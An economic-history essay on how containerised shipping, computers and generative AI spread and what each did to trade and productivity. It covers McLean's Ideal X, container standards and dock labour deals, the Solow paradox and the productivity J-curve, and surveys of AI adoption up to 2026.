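A typical oceangoing ship of the 1950s carried about 200,000 separate crates, bags, barrels and bales, according to *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time* (Levinson, 2017). Dockworkers took each item off a truck or train and put it in a warehouse. When the ship was ready, they stacked the items on pallets, and a winch lifted the pallets into the hold, where other dockworkers unpacked them and stowed every item by hand. Dockworkers at the destination port did all this in reverse. Moving goods across an ocean often cost 15% or even 20% of their value.

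Most of the cost of a shipment arose on land. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) cites a 1964 estimate that ports accounted for 49% of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France, and the sea voyage for 24%. Slow loading also kept ships idle. A typical transatlantic cargo ship spent as much time in port as at sea, according to The New York Review of Books.

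Malcom McLean, who owned a large trucking company in North Carolina, wanted to send his trailers by sea to avoid crowded coastal highways. Trailers on wheels took up too much room and could not be stacked, so he decided to ship only their bodies. Federal rules barred trucking companies from owning ships, so in 1955 he sold his trucking business and bought a shipping line. On 26 April 1956 his converted tanker, the *Ideal X*, left Newark, New Jersey, for Houston carrying 58 trailer bodies.

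Levinson reports in *The Box* (2006) that loading loose cargo cost $5.83 a ton in 1956, compared with 15.8 cents a ton on the *Ideal X*, a saving of 97%. The lower figure was an estimate by McLean's own experts, according to a passage quoted in *The Objective Standard*. Both figures cover only loading, so the percentage saved on a whole shipment was much smaller.

### Ships, cranes and land

The *Ideal X* carried its boxes on a platform above the deck. In October 1957 McLean's company, later called Sea-Land, introduced the *Gateway City*, a cargo ship rebuilt with racks for stacking boxes below deck as well as above. It was shorter than the *Ideal X* but held 226 boxes, according to TR News (2006). The first crane designed for containers followed in January 1959. It could load a 20-ton box every three minutes, more than 40 times the average rate of a gang of dockworkers.

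Faster loading let each ship make more voyages. A ship that spends 10 days at sea and 10 in port on each voyage makes about 18 voyages a year. If it needs only two days in port, it can make about 30. Faster loading also made larger ships worth building. A large ship carries each ton more cheaply at sea, but when dockworkers loaded it by hand, it lost much of that advantage because it spent longer in port.

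Ports had to change more than ships did. Containers needed acres of open ground instead of covered piers and sheds, with roads and railway lines close to the dock. Container ships also needed deeper water because they sit lower than older cargo ships. Ports that were already deep were cheaper to convert, and *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) uses this difference to study the effects of container ports. It finds that American counties near container ports grew by an additional 70% between 1950 and 2010.

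All this was expensive. According to Rua (2014), *Diffusion of Containerization*, a crane cost $1.75 million in 1977 and waterfront land at least $250,000 an acre. American shipowners, terminal operators and port agencies invested $7.5 billion in ships, containers and port facilities between 1968 and 1973.

Railways extended the system inland. In 1967 eleven European railways formed a joint company to carry containers, and in 1968 landlocked Austria and Switzerland began sending containers by train to foreign ports. By 1972 Britain's Far East service alone ran trains between its port and six inland terminals.

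The consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised on British container ports in 1967, measured the early results in 1972. The table gives figures that Bernhofen and colleagues took from its report.

| Measure | 1965 | 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of dock labour, tons per hour | 1.7 | 30 |
| Average ship size, gross tons | 8,400 | 19,700 |
| European ports loading ships for Australia | 11 | 3 |
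| Insurance, Australia to Europe, per ton | £0.24 | £0.04 |
| Cost of capital tied up in transit, Hamburg to Sydney, per ton | £2 | £1 |

### Agreeing on a box

At first, each shipping company ordered boxes to suit its own cargo and routes. Sea-Land's were 35 feet long, the most that many American highways allowed. Matson, which sailed between California and Hawaii, used 24-foot boxes. The companies also used different designs for the corner fittings that cranes used to lift the boxes. A factory that packed goods in one company's container could therefore send them only on that company's ships, and had to return the empty box to the same company.

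The US Navy worried that in a war it might have to rely on ships and containers that did not fit together. It urged American transport companies to discuss standards, and they began doing so in 1958. In 1961 the Federal Maritime Board chose lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet and limited its construction subsidies to ships designed for them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the same lengths in 1964, along with some smaller sizes that Europeans wanted. Neither Sea-Land's containers nor Matson's matched the standard.

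Corner fittings were harder to agree on because Sea-Land held patents on a design that worked. The negotiators had left McLean out of their talks but eventually turned to him, and he let the whole industry use the patents royalty-free. ISO agreed on rules for strength and lifting in 1965 and completed a full set of standards in 1970. This delay was mainly institutional, since the companies had several workable designs but could not settle on one.

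Although Levinson calls the variety of boxes the biggest barrier to container shipping, a company that controlled its own ships, cranes and containers could manage without a common standard. Sea-Land opened its Atlantic service in 1966 with its own 35-foot boxes. The standard was more useful to smaller lines and their customers. Once a box could travel on almost any ship, leasing companies bought large numbers of containers, and shipping lines could rent them instead of buying their own.

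### Freight priced by commodity

Pricing rules had held containers back even before McLean. American regulators set rail freight rates by commodity, so a ton of radios cost more to send than a ton of soap. In 1931 the Interstate Commerce Commission ruled that a railway could not charge less for a container than the rate for the most valuable commodity inside it. At hypothetical rates of $40 a ton for radios and $10 for soap, five tons of each would cost $250 to send separately and $400 in one container. The ruling removed most of customers' reason to use containers, and the railways' early services faded.

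Ocean shipping had a similar problem. Most lines on international routes belonged to price-setting groups called conferences, which also charged by commodity. The cost of moving a sealed container hardly depends on what is in it, but customers could not get the full benefit of this while the price depended on the contents. Lines gradually moved towards a single charge per container. American laws passed in 1980 and 1984 then made it much easier for railways and shipping lines to negotiate contracts with individual customers.

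### What dockworkers received in return

Dockworkers had far more power than the Luddites, because a strike could close a port. When other American lines tried to follow McLean into container shipping in the late 1950s, unions on both coasts opposed them, and employers eventually paid for the dockworkers' consent.

On the West Coast, Harry Bridges's longshoremen's union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement in 1960. Employers gained the right to bring in machines, use smaller gangs and drop rules that made dockworkers handle the same cargo twice. In return, they paid about $5 million a year into a fund for the workers. They also promised fully registered longshoremen, but not casual workers, a minimum weekly income and no layoffs. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years' service received $7,920, and others could retire early with monthly payments. Few container ships called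 at these ports yet, so many of the employers' early savings came from dropping the old work rules.

The East Coast union, led by Teddy Gleason, held out longer. In 1960, arbitrators in New York awarded it up to $1 for each ton of container cargo. A settlement in 1965, after another strike, cut the standard New York gang from 20 men to 17 in stages. In exchange, employers guaranteed eligible dockworkers 1,600 hours' pay a year from 1966, whether or not there was work for them. They later raised the guarantee to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week.

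These disputes may have delayed some lines by several years, but they did not stop Sea-Land, which expanded to Puerto Rico, California and Alaska before the East Coast settlement. Opposition abroad could be just as damaging, because container shipping needs equipment and willing workers at both ends of the route. When the Grace Line sent its first container ship to Venezuela in 1960, dockworkers there at first refused to unload it.

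### New York and London

New York and London each had about 50,000 dockworkers in the decade after the Second World War. New York's piers stood among crowded streets, with poor access to railways and no room to store thousands of containers. In 1955 New Jersey announced a large new port at Elizabeth, across the harbour, and Sea-Land set up its first terminal at nearby Newark.

In 1960 more than 75% of the cargo entering the New York area landed in Manhattan or Brooklyn, according to Orszag in *One Book Explains the Rise of Globalization*. By 1970 almost two-thirds came through New Jersey. New York City had tried to keep the ships by rebuilding its piers, but its costly 1963 terminal on Manhattan's west side was useless for containers. Levinson argues in *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York* that the loss of shipping badly damaged the city's economy because factories no longer had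 to be near the docks.

London's old docks also lost their trade, some of it to Tilbury, farther down the Thames. The dockers' union refused to handle containers at Tilbury's new terminal from early 1968 until 1970, and ships went elsewhere. Felixstowe, a small port on the east coast, eventually handled 40% of Britain's container traffic, according to *The Container That Changed the World*. As with the German bans on the ribbon loom, the technology moved to a place where people would accept it. Despite the union's refusal, the share of British trade suited to containers that travelled in them rose from about 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973.

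### Military cargo for Vietnam

The American build-up in South Vietnam in 1965 overwhelmed the ports of Saigon and Da Nang, where ships waited to unload loose cargo. McLean persuaded sceptical military leaders to try containers and won a contract in 1967. Sea-Land turned Cam Ranh Bay into a container port, and by 1970 half the military cargo on the most important routes travelled in containers.

The contract also helped start commercial container trade across the Pacific. It paid for the round trip, but the army had little to send home, so Sea-Land's ships could stop in Japan on the way back at little extra cost. From 1968 they carried Japanese televisions and stereos to the United States.

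According to a summary of *The Box* on gCaptain, only the container's success in Vietnam persuaded the world of its potential. This claim is more convincing for the Pacific than for the Atlantic, because Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany opened container services to the United States in 1966, a year before McLean won the Vietnam contract.

### Why countries adopted when they did

A container port is worth little if the ports it trades with have no container cranes. Economists call this a *network effect*, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. In a simplified form of Rua's model, a country builds a container port if

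(fee per ton − running cost per ton) × expected container traffic > cost of building

Suppose a port needs two cranes and 50 acres to handle containers, which would cost about $17 million at 1977 prices, and would earn $2 a ton after running costs. Ignoring interest, it needs about 430,000 tons of container traffic a year to recover the money in 20 years. If it handles a million tons a year but only a fifth of that is with places that have container ports, it can expect at most 200,000 tons and should wait. Building pays once those places account for half its trade. Port managers may therefore have delayed building even though they understood containers well.

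Rua collected adoption dates for 145 countries. Apart from the pioneers, most countries adopted containers only after partners accounting for more than 60% of their trade had done so. The United States and Australia could start alone because they had enough domestic trade. Among countries other than oil exporters, one whose share of trade with the United States was 10 percentage points higher was almost twice as likely to adopt at any given time. Richer countries were also more likely to adopt, but Colombia, India, Nigeria and the Philippines all adopted before 1971.

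Trading partners often have similar incomes and grow at the same time, so these patterns could partly reflect shared conditions. Rua checked this for the amount of cargo each country sent in containers, using partners' adoption five years earlier and leaving out the earliest adopters. The link with partners' adoption remained. Adoption by neighbouring countries had no special effect, which suggests that trade mattered more than seeing neighbours use the technology.

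Network effects delay the start of a technology's spread but can speed it up later. Containers reached half of the countries in Rua's data within about 20 years of the *Ideal X*'s 1956 voyage. Comin and Hobijn estimate that trucks took 35 years to spread that far and rail freight took 79. Container use within each country grew more slowly. Many firms could not fill a whole container, and shipping lines offered little service for smaller loads until the 1980s. Countries with longer railways used containers more.

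### Trade and freight rates

World trade grew about sevenfold in real terms between the early 1960s and 1990. To estimate the container's contribution, Bernhofen and colleagues tracked trade in about 500 products roughly every five years from 1962 to 1990. They counted a pair of countries as containerised once both had a container port or rail terminal, and compared trade growth between containerised pairs with trade growth between other pairs. They adjusted for trade agreements and for anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given period.

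Journalists have often quoted two figures from an earlier draft, Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2013), which put the increase in trade among 22 industrial countries at 320% after five years and 790% after twenty. The second figure is wrong because it adds the percentage increases for four successive periods (320, 232, 156 and 82) instead of compounding them. Compounded, they imply that trade grew 65-fold. The version published in 2016 gives 168% after five years and 1,240% after fifteen, with no twenty-year figure.

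Even an increase of 1,240% is hard to accept as the effect of containers, since it is larger than the whole growth of world trade. The estimate is so large partly because the method counts every product traded by every pair of countries equally. Half of these flows were worth less than about $80,000 a year, so a large average increase can add little to total trade. The comparison is also fragile because 21 of the 22 countries had adopted containers by 1971, which left few pairs without them. Bernhofen and colleagues advise caution about treating these estimates as the effect of containers, because countries may have built container ports where trade was already about to grow.

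Their second comparison is more convincing. A 1968 study by German engineers had listed which products would fit in containers. Between pairs of industrial countries, trade in those products grew by 17% more than trade in other products in the five years after both countries adopted containers. If trade between two countries had surged for some other reason, both groups of products should have been affected. The 17% may be too low, because better ports and railways also helped goods that did not fit in containers, such as cars. When Bernhofen and colleagues removed products that seemed to be misclassified in the 1968 list, the gain rose to 53% after five years and 85% after ten.

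The economist David Hummels (2007) found in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization* that ocean freight rates changed little between 1952 and 1970 and then rose until the mid-1980s. Rates should have fallen if containers made shipping much cheaper. Bridgman's *Market Entry and Trade Weighted Import Costs* likewise shows little decline in the freight cost of American imports from 1974 to 2006.

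Oil prices help explain why shipping rates rose despite the use of containers. The price of crude oil rose more than 650% between 1972 and 1980, which could have outweighed any savings from containers. Hummels found that exporters who used containers more had lower shipping costs. In 1972, Sea-Land began using eight ships that could travel at 33 knots, far faster than other cargo ships, but they burned so much fuel that the company sold them to the US Navy in 1981 and 1982.

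Ocean freight rates also leave out much of what customers saved. Containers cut the journey between Europe and Australia from 70 days to 34. By McKinsey's figures, lower insurance and less capital tied up in transit saved £1.20 a ton on cargo worth about £60 a ton. If freight cost 15% of the cargo's value, or £9 a ton, this saving was equivalent to a 13% cut in the freight rate. Customers also gained from less theft, cheaper handling on land and more predictable deliveries.

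Hummels's freight rates are therefore consistent with containers having increased trade, but these savings are too small to make a thirteenfold increase plausible. Governments also cut tariffs in the same decades. The economists Scott Baier and Jeffrey Bergstrand estimated in 2001 that lower tariffs contributed over three times as much as cheaper transport to the growth of trade among rich countries between the late 1950s and the late 1980s.

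## Computers missing from the productivity statistics, 1970s to 2005

For years, economists struggled to find any productivity gain from computers. American firms bought computers in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity grew more slowly than before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the *Solow paradox*.

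### Two slowdowns and a surge

From 1948 to 1973 American labour productivity grew by 2.9% a year, fast enough to double in 24 years. After 1973 it grew by 1.1% a year, a rate at which doubling takes 63 years. Annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports these figures and also shows that computers, telephone equipment, copiers and similar devices rose from 22% of business spending on equipment in 1977 to 34% in 1997.

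Labour productivity growth then recovered to more than 2.5% a year from 1995, compared with about 1.4% over the previous 20 years, according to the *Economic Report of the President* (2007). The recovery lasted about a decade. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) puts total factor productivity growth at 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 and 0.40% in 2005–2017.

The paradox combines two questions: why productivity growth slowed after 1973, and why computers did not speed it up again. Zvi Griliches, who had studied hybrid corn, insisted on separating them and called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem". Productivity growth slowed in most industrial countries at about the same time, so computers may have had little to do with it.

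### A small share of capital

The simplest explanation is that firms did not yet have enough computers to make much difference to the whole economy. Two economists at the Federal Reserve made this case in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994). Their method resembles the one Crafts used for steam:

contribution to growth = computers' share of income × growth of the computer stock

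In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by 17% a year, but it earned only 1.4% of business income. Multiplying the two gives hardware's contribution to growth, about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

Nobody can observe what a computer earns, so Oliner and Sichel estimated it as the amount that would make the computer worth buying. In 1997 the owner of a personal computer needed a normal return of about 4% of its value, plus 30% for depreciation and 34% for the fall in computer prices. A $1,000 computer therefore had to earn about $680 that year. Even at this rate, computers' total earnings were small because the stock of computers was small. Triplett reports that assuming much higher returns raised computers' contribution only to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

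Computer prices fell by nearly 28% a year after 1995, according to Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), and firms bought far more machines. Using the same arithmetic as the earlier studies, Oliner and Sichel (2000) estimated in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* that computers, software and communication equipment together added about 1.1 percentage points a year to output growth in 1996–99, up from half a point before. Labour productivity growth rose by about one point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. They attributed almost half a point of that rise to greater use of information technology and another quarter of a point to more efficient production of computers and chips.

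Other economists got very different results from similar data. The table shows the estimates that Oliner and Sichel compared, which cover only computer hardware in the late 1990s.

| Estimate by | Contribution to output growth, points a year | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Karl Whelan | over 0.8 | Counts old computers as fully productive until firms scrap them |
| Oliner and Sichel | 0.6 | – |
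| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 0.36 | Uses a broader measure of output and assumes new computers take a year to become productive |
| Michael Kiley | below zero | Subtracts output lost while firms install new computers |

Kiley expected the contribution to turn positive once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel replied that mature computer systems also need constant support and training, so the costs would not fall as much as he assumed.

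The small share explains well why computers did not lift national growth before 1995. It can't show whether computers changed how well firms worked, because the method assumes that computers earn the same net return as any other investment. It also doesn't explain the slowdown after 1973.

### Output that the statistics missed

Griliches suggested that computers had produced real gains that did not show up in the statistics. More than 70% of private computer investment was in trade, finance and other services, where statisticians have trouble measuring output.

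Cash machines show how productivity statistics could miss the benefits of computers. A withdrawal from a machine cost a bank about half as much as one from a human teller, but customers made about twice as many withdrawals, each for less money, so the bank's total cost hardly changed. Most of the benefit was that customers could get cash when they wanted it. Banks usually did not charge for this, so it did not count as output.

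Triplett also describes an American toy company that used computers and cheap communications to move its manufacturing to Asia and its billing to the Caribbean, leaving only the head office in the United States. The company became much more profitable, but American statisticians had no good way to measure what a head office produces.

Measurement errors explain the productivity slowdown only if they grew after 1973. In the 1990s a government commission estimated that official figures overstated American inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, which would make real output growth look too low. But if the error was just as large in the 1960s, correcting it would raise measured growth in both periods and leave the slowdown unchanged.

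Measured growth could also have fallen because badly measured industries became a larger part of the economy, but this effect is small. If statisticians understate growth in services by one percentage point a year, and services rise from 40% to 50% of output, measured growth falls by only 0.1 points. The slowdown was also abrupt, while the shift to services was gradual. Triplett concludes that mismeasurement probably hid some of the computer's contribution but was too small to resolve the paradox.

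Some well-measured industries showed the same pattern. Stiroh found that in several computer-intensive industries, TFP growth fell as computer use rose. One of them made stone, clay and glass products, whose output is fairly easy to count.

### Gains from making computers

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubted that firms using computers had gained much even after 1995. In 1999 he argued that the entire improvement in productivity growth came from the factories that made computers. An industry's contribution is roughly its share of output multiplied by its productivity growth:

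- before 1995: 0.9% × 25.1% = 0.23 points a year
- after 1995: 1.5% × 35.1% = 0.53 points a year

Computer makers had therefore added about 0.3 points to growth. Gordon thought much of the remaining acceleration was temporary, because productivity usually rises quickly in a boom. After removing this effect, he estimated the lasting improvement in the whole economy at 0.3 points, so he could attribute none of it to computer users. Revised official data then raised his estimate to 0.5 points, with 0.2 points attributable to computer users.

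Oliner and Sichel agreed with Gordon about the computer makers but disagreed about how much of the remaining growth was temporary, which was hard to settle during a boom. Productivity continued to grow quickly through the recession of 2001, so the boom cannot have been the whole explanation. But Gordon's broader doubt looks stronger given what followed. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) found that information technology still contributed to productivity growth after 2004 but no longer gave it the boost of the previous decade. Chips were still improving rapidly, so a lack of better hardware does not explain the change.

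### The comparison with the dynamo

Paul David offered a more hopeful explanation in 1990. He argued that factory owners had needed decades to reorganise around electric motors, and that offices would likewise need time to reorganise around computers. On this view, it was too early in 1987 to expect productivity gains.

David and Wright later compared the two technologies' progress. Computers provided 0.6% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 18.4% in 1992. The later shares are much larger than the 1.4% above because they compare computers only with other equipment, at constant prices. By this measure, computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through American manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century.

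David and Wright warned against using the comparison to make forecasts. Similar numbers could be a coincidence, and computers' future depended on decisions that firms and governments had not yet made. History could show that disappointment was premature, but not that a surge had to come, or when. Triplett also doubted that electricity was a useful guide, and quoted Mokyr's warning that historical analogies are especially dangerous when applied to technology.

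The productivity surge that began in 1995 seemed to prove David right. It came a little over forty years after the first commercial computers, just as American factory productivity had taken off about forty years after the first power station. But the later evidence from hydropower sites and North Carolina's cotton mills weakens the comparison, because it suggests that electrified factories became more productive well before the 1920s.

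David argued in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that slow reorganisation, mismeasurement and exaggerated hopes were all likely results of the same transition, so economists did not have to choose among them. He also blamed the personal computer's general-purpose design, which let it do many office jobs but gave firms less reason to reorganise any one of them than a machine built for that job would have.

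### Evidence from individual firms

Data on firms test David's explanation better than national totals do. If reorganisation takes time, a firm's computers should become more productive over several years.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They calculated how much each firm's output grew beyond what its extra labour and other capital would explain, then compared this with the growth of its computer stock. Computers added about as much to output as they cost over one-year intervals, and up to five times as much over intervals of five to seven years.

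Suppose a firm's computers cost 1% of its output each year, and the firm increases its stock of computers by 20%. Output should rise by 0.2% if the returns are normal, or by 1% if they are five times as high.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the difference reflects new procedures, training and other changes that firms made after buying the machines. An earlier draft, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), describes a wholesaler that introduced a computer system to manage its stock and then changed how it handled goods. Its TFP grew by more than 9% a quarter. The wholesaler held much less of each product but stocked many more products, so its total inventory hardly changed and did not reflect the improvement.

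Part of the rise in returns could be a statistical effect. Records of a firm's computers contain errors that can hide the small real changes from one year to the next. Over seven years the real changes are larger, so the link with output is easier to see, even if computers were just as productive from the start. Firms that were growing for other reasons may also have bought more computers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt noted in *Beyond Computation* (2000) that these gains came before the national surge. Computers were still a small part of the economy, so even high returns in large firms would have added little to national growth.

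Firms that combined computers with decentralised work, in which employees make more of their own decisions, were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither, according to AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of a 1998 article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off. AT&T had faced a similar problem when its automatic switches did not fit its manual billing system.

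Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) combined data on computers at several hundred large American firms with a survey of how those firms organised work. Firms with more computers tended to have more decentralised work and more skilled employees, and firms that combined all three were more productive than the separate effects of each would suggest. But the survey recorded each firm's organisation only once, in the mid-1990s, so it cannot show whether firms reorganised because of their computers or had always worked that way.

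*Americans Do IT Better*, by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), compares workplaces in Britain under different owners. American-owned workplaces got more output from their computers than those owned by other foreign multinationals, especially in the industries behind the American productivity surge. All the workplaces were in Britain, so differences in national laws or infrastructure can't explain the gap. When American multinationals took over British workplaces, the computers there became more productive. Takeovers by other multinationals had no such effect. American firms might have been better at picking workplaces that were about to improve, but the result is still strong evidence that management mattered. In a wider European sample, most of the American advantage was associated with stricter practices for hiring, promoting, rewarding and dismissing staff.

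### The productivity J-curve

If reorganisation is an investment, standard statistics record it badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the resulting error the *productivity J-curve*, and they developed the idea partly with AI in mind.

Suppose an insurance company's 100 workers process 1,000 claims a day. The company assigns 10 of them to spend a year redesigning its work around a new computer system. The other 90 process 900 claims a day, so measured productivity falls by 10%, from 10 claims per worker to 9. But the 10 workers are producing a better way to handle claims, which statisticians do not count as output. If that is worth as much as the claims they would otherwise have processed, the company's true output has not fallen.

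The next year all 100 workers go back to processing claims and handle 1,200 a day, so measured productivity rises by a third, from 9 to 12. The gain seems to have required no investment because the official figures don't count the 100 claims a day that the company gave up for a year to achieve it. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first, and its later growth is too high. A graph of the error dips and then rises in the shape of a J.

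For the whole economy, the error is

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (m − 1) × s × (i − k)

Here s is computer investment as a share of output, i is the growth rate of that investment, and k is the growth rate of the capital stock. The multiplier m is the total value a firm creates for each dollar it spends on computers, including the value of hidden investments such as training and new procedures. If m is 1, there is no hidden investment and no error.

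Suppose m is 10, s is 2%, computer investment grows by 12% a year and capital grows by 4%. Measured TFP growth is then too low by 9 × 0.02 × 8%, or about 1.4 percentage points a year. If growth in computer investment later slows to 1%, measured TFP growth becomes too high by about 0.5 points. The error disappears when computer investment and capital grow at the same rate, even if firms are still making large hidden investments.

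Brynjolfsson and colleagues set the multiplier at 10 for both hardware and software, based on share prices. An earlier study had found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of a firm's market value, give or take about $8. In the published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), the adjustment raises the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

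The multiplier is the weakest part of the calculation. Investors may value a firm highly because it has good managers or little competition, and such firms may also buy more computers. Share prices can also be too high, as many technology shares were in the late 1990s. If the true multiplier is 3 rather than 10, the error is less than a quarter as large.

The J-curve also does little to explain the weak growth of the 1970s and 1980s, because in the estimates of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the measurement errors from hardware and software became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark. At the end of that decade, hidden investment related to software was lowering measured TFP growth by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which suggests that the surge was even stronger than it looked.

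### Industries that used computers

If computers made firms more productive, productivity should have grown faster in the industries that invested heavily in them. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) tested this using data on 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. It measured each industry's reliance on computers by the share of its investment that went into them.

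Output per worker grew faster in industries that invested more in computers, but almost entirely because of the industries that made computers and related electronics. With those industries included, output per worker grew by about 10% more per decade for each standard deviation of extra computer investment, a typical difference between industries. Among the 359 industries that didn't make computers or related electronics, heavy computer users gained a lead of at most a few per cent in the late 1990s and had lost it by 2009.

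Acemoglu and colleagues also tried a measure based on factories' use of 17 technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Industries that used more of these did raise output per worker faster in the 1980s and 1990s, but their advantage stopped growing after about 1999.

Output in these industries fell relative to that of other industries, and output per worker rose only because employment fell faster. This was unexpected, because an industry that cuts its costs would normally lower its prices and sell more. If statisticians had missed improvements in quality, real output might have seemed to fall when it had not, but the industries' sales in dollars fell too.

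This is strong evidence against the view that computers transformed American manufacturing. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, since trade, finance and other services accounted for most investment in computers. Competition from imports may also have reduced output in some industries that were becoming more efficient. The firm studies could still be right if well-managed firms gained from computers while others in the same industry wasted money on them.

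### The slowdown after 2004

Mismeasurement became a popular explanation again when productivity growth slowed after 2004. People were spending more time on free online services such as search engines and social media, which add little to measured output even when users value them highly.

Unmeasured output could explain the productivity slowdown only if there were a great deal of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that if American TFP had kept growing as it did in 1995–2004, annual output at the end of 2017 would have been $3.46 trillion, or about 17%, higher. Chad Syverson, one of those colleagues, had concluded in a 2017 article that unmeasured benefits from digital goods were too small to fill such a gap. Labour productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries, according to Syverson's 2022 slides, *The Productivity J-Curve*. His 2017 article found no clear relationship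 between the size of the fall and how heavily a country produced or used information technology. There should have been one if unmeasured digital output were the cause.

Hidden investment does not solve the problem either. The table shows average TFP growth before and after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted it for hidden investment related to research, software and hardware.

| TFP growth, % a year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Fall |
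|---|---|---|---|
| Official measure | 1.63 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| Adjusted for hidden investment | 2.53 | 0.85 | 1.68 |

The adjustment raises growth in both periods, but more in the first, so the slowdown becomes larger. This result assumes that each dollar spent on technology came with the same amount of hidden investment throughout. If firms needed much more training and reorganisation per dollar after 2004, hidden investment could explain part of the slowdown, but the estimates do not test this.

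## How fast AI itself has spread and what it has changed by the end of 2026

Americans took up generative AI faster than they had taken up personal computers or the internet, but by late 2026 economists could detect little effect on national productivity. Generative AI produces text, images or computer code on request. It reached a mass public in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. American productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s, and economists disagree about whether AI contributed much to the increase.

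### Users, firms and hours

A quarterly survey has tracked Americans' use of generative AI since 2024. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives the share of adults aged 18 to 64 who use it for any purpose, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), by the same researchers, covers use on the job. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds their estimates of how much working time involves AI and how much time workers think it saves.

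| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for work | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours that it assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours that it saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Most people who use AI at work use it lightly. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, half used AI in their work, but only 13% did so every day, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

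Some firms are quickly increasing how intensively they use AI. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the records of organisations that buy ChatGPT's enterprise version. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for them grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among firms that had signed up by June 2025, so about half of the increase came from existing customers. All five authors worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors. The amount of text is also a poor measure of value, since a model can write more without being more useful.

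Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues compare a US Census Bureau figure of about 17% for March 2026 with one of 88% from the consulting firm McKinsey. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, nearly all small or medium-sized, while large corporations, which are much more likely to use AI, dominate McKinsey's sample.

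### Personal computers and the internet at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared the adoption of generative AI, personal computers and the internet by copying the wording of older government surveys on the two earlier technologies. They counted from each technology's first mass-market launch: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. After about two years, 39.5% of adults used generative AI, compared with 20% for the internet. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years, the earliest date with data.

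The comparison somewhat favors AI, because a household had to buy a computer before it could use one, whereas ChatGPT was free to try and ran on computers and phones people already owned. Bick and colleagues think cost and portability explain why AI spread faster than the personal computer at home. They found that AI had spread at work only about as fast as the personal computer did.

### Why fast sign-up has had a small effect

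AI's low fixed cost for users removes one of the main causes of delay in earlier cases. American mill owners stayed with water power partly because steam engines were expensive and they had already paid for their dams. In simulations by Hornbeck and colleagues, a technology with low fixed costs spread much faster than one with high fixed costs. A firm that subscribes to a chatbot does not have to scrap anything, and it can cancel if the chatbot is useless.

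The same low cost makes the number of users a weaker sign of benefit. A mill owner who bought a steam engine expected to run it every working day, but counts of AI users include people who ask a free chatbot two questions a month.

To use AI for a large part of its work, a firm still has to make complementary investments. It has to give the AI access to its records, decide who checks the results, and change jobs it designed for people. Some of the obstacles are institutional. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, compared with the 61% predicted from their tasks. Use is also lower than predicted for tasks such as prescribing treatment, where privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter a great deal.

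Encouragement from employers may also increase AI use. In the 2024 survey by Bick and colleagues, 83% of workers whose employers encouraged them to use AI did so, compared with 7% of those who reported no encouragement. Some employers may have encouraged AI because their staff had already found uses for it, so the gap probably overstates the effect of encouragement.

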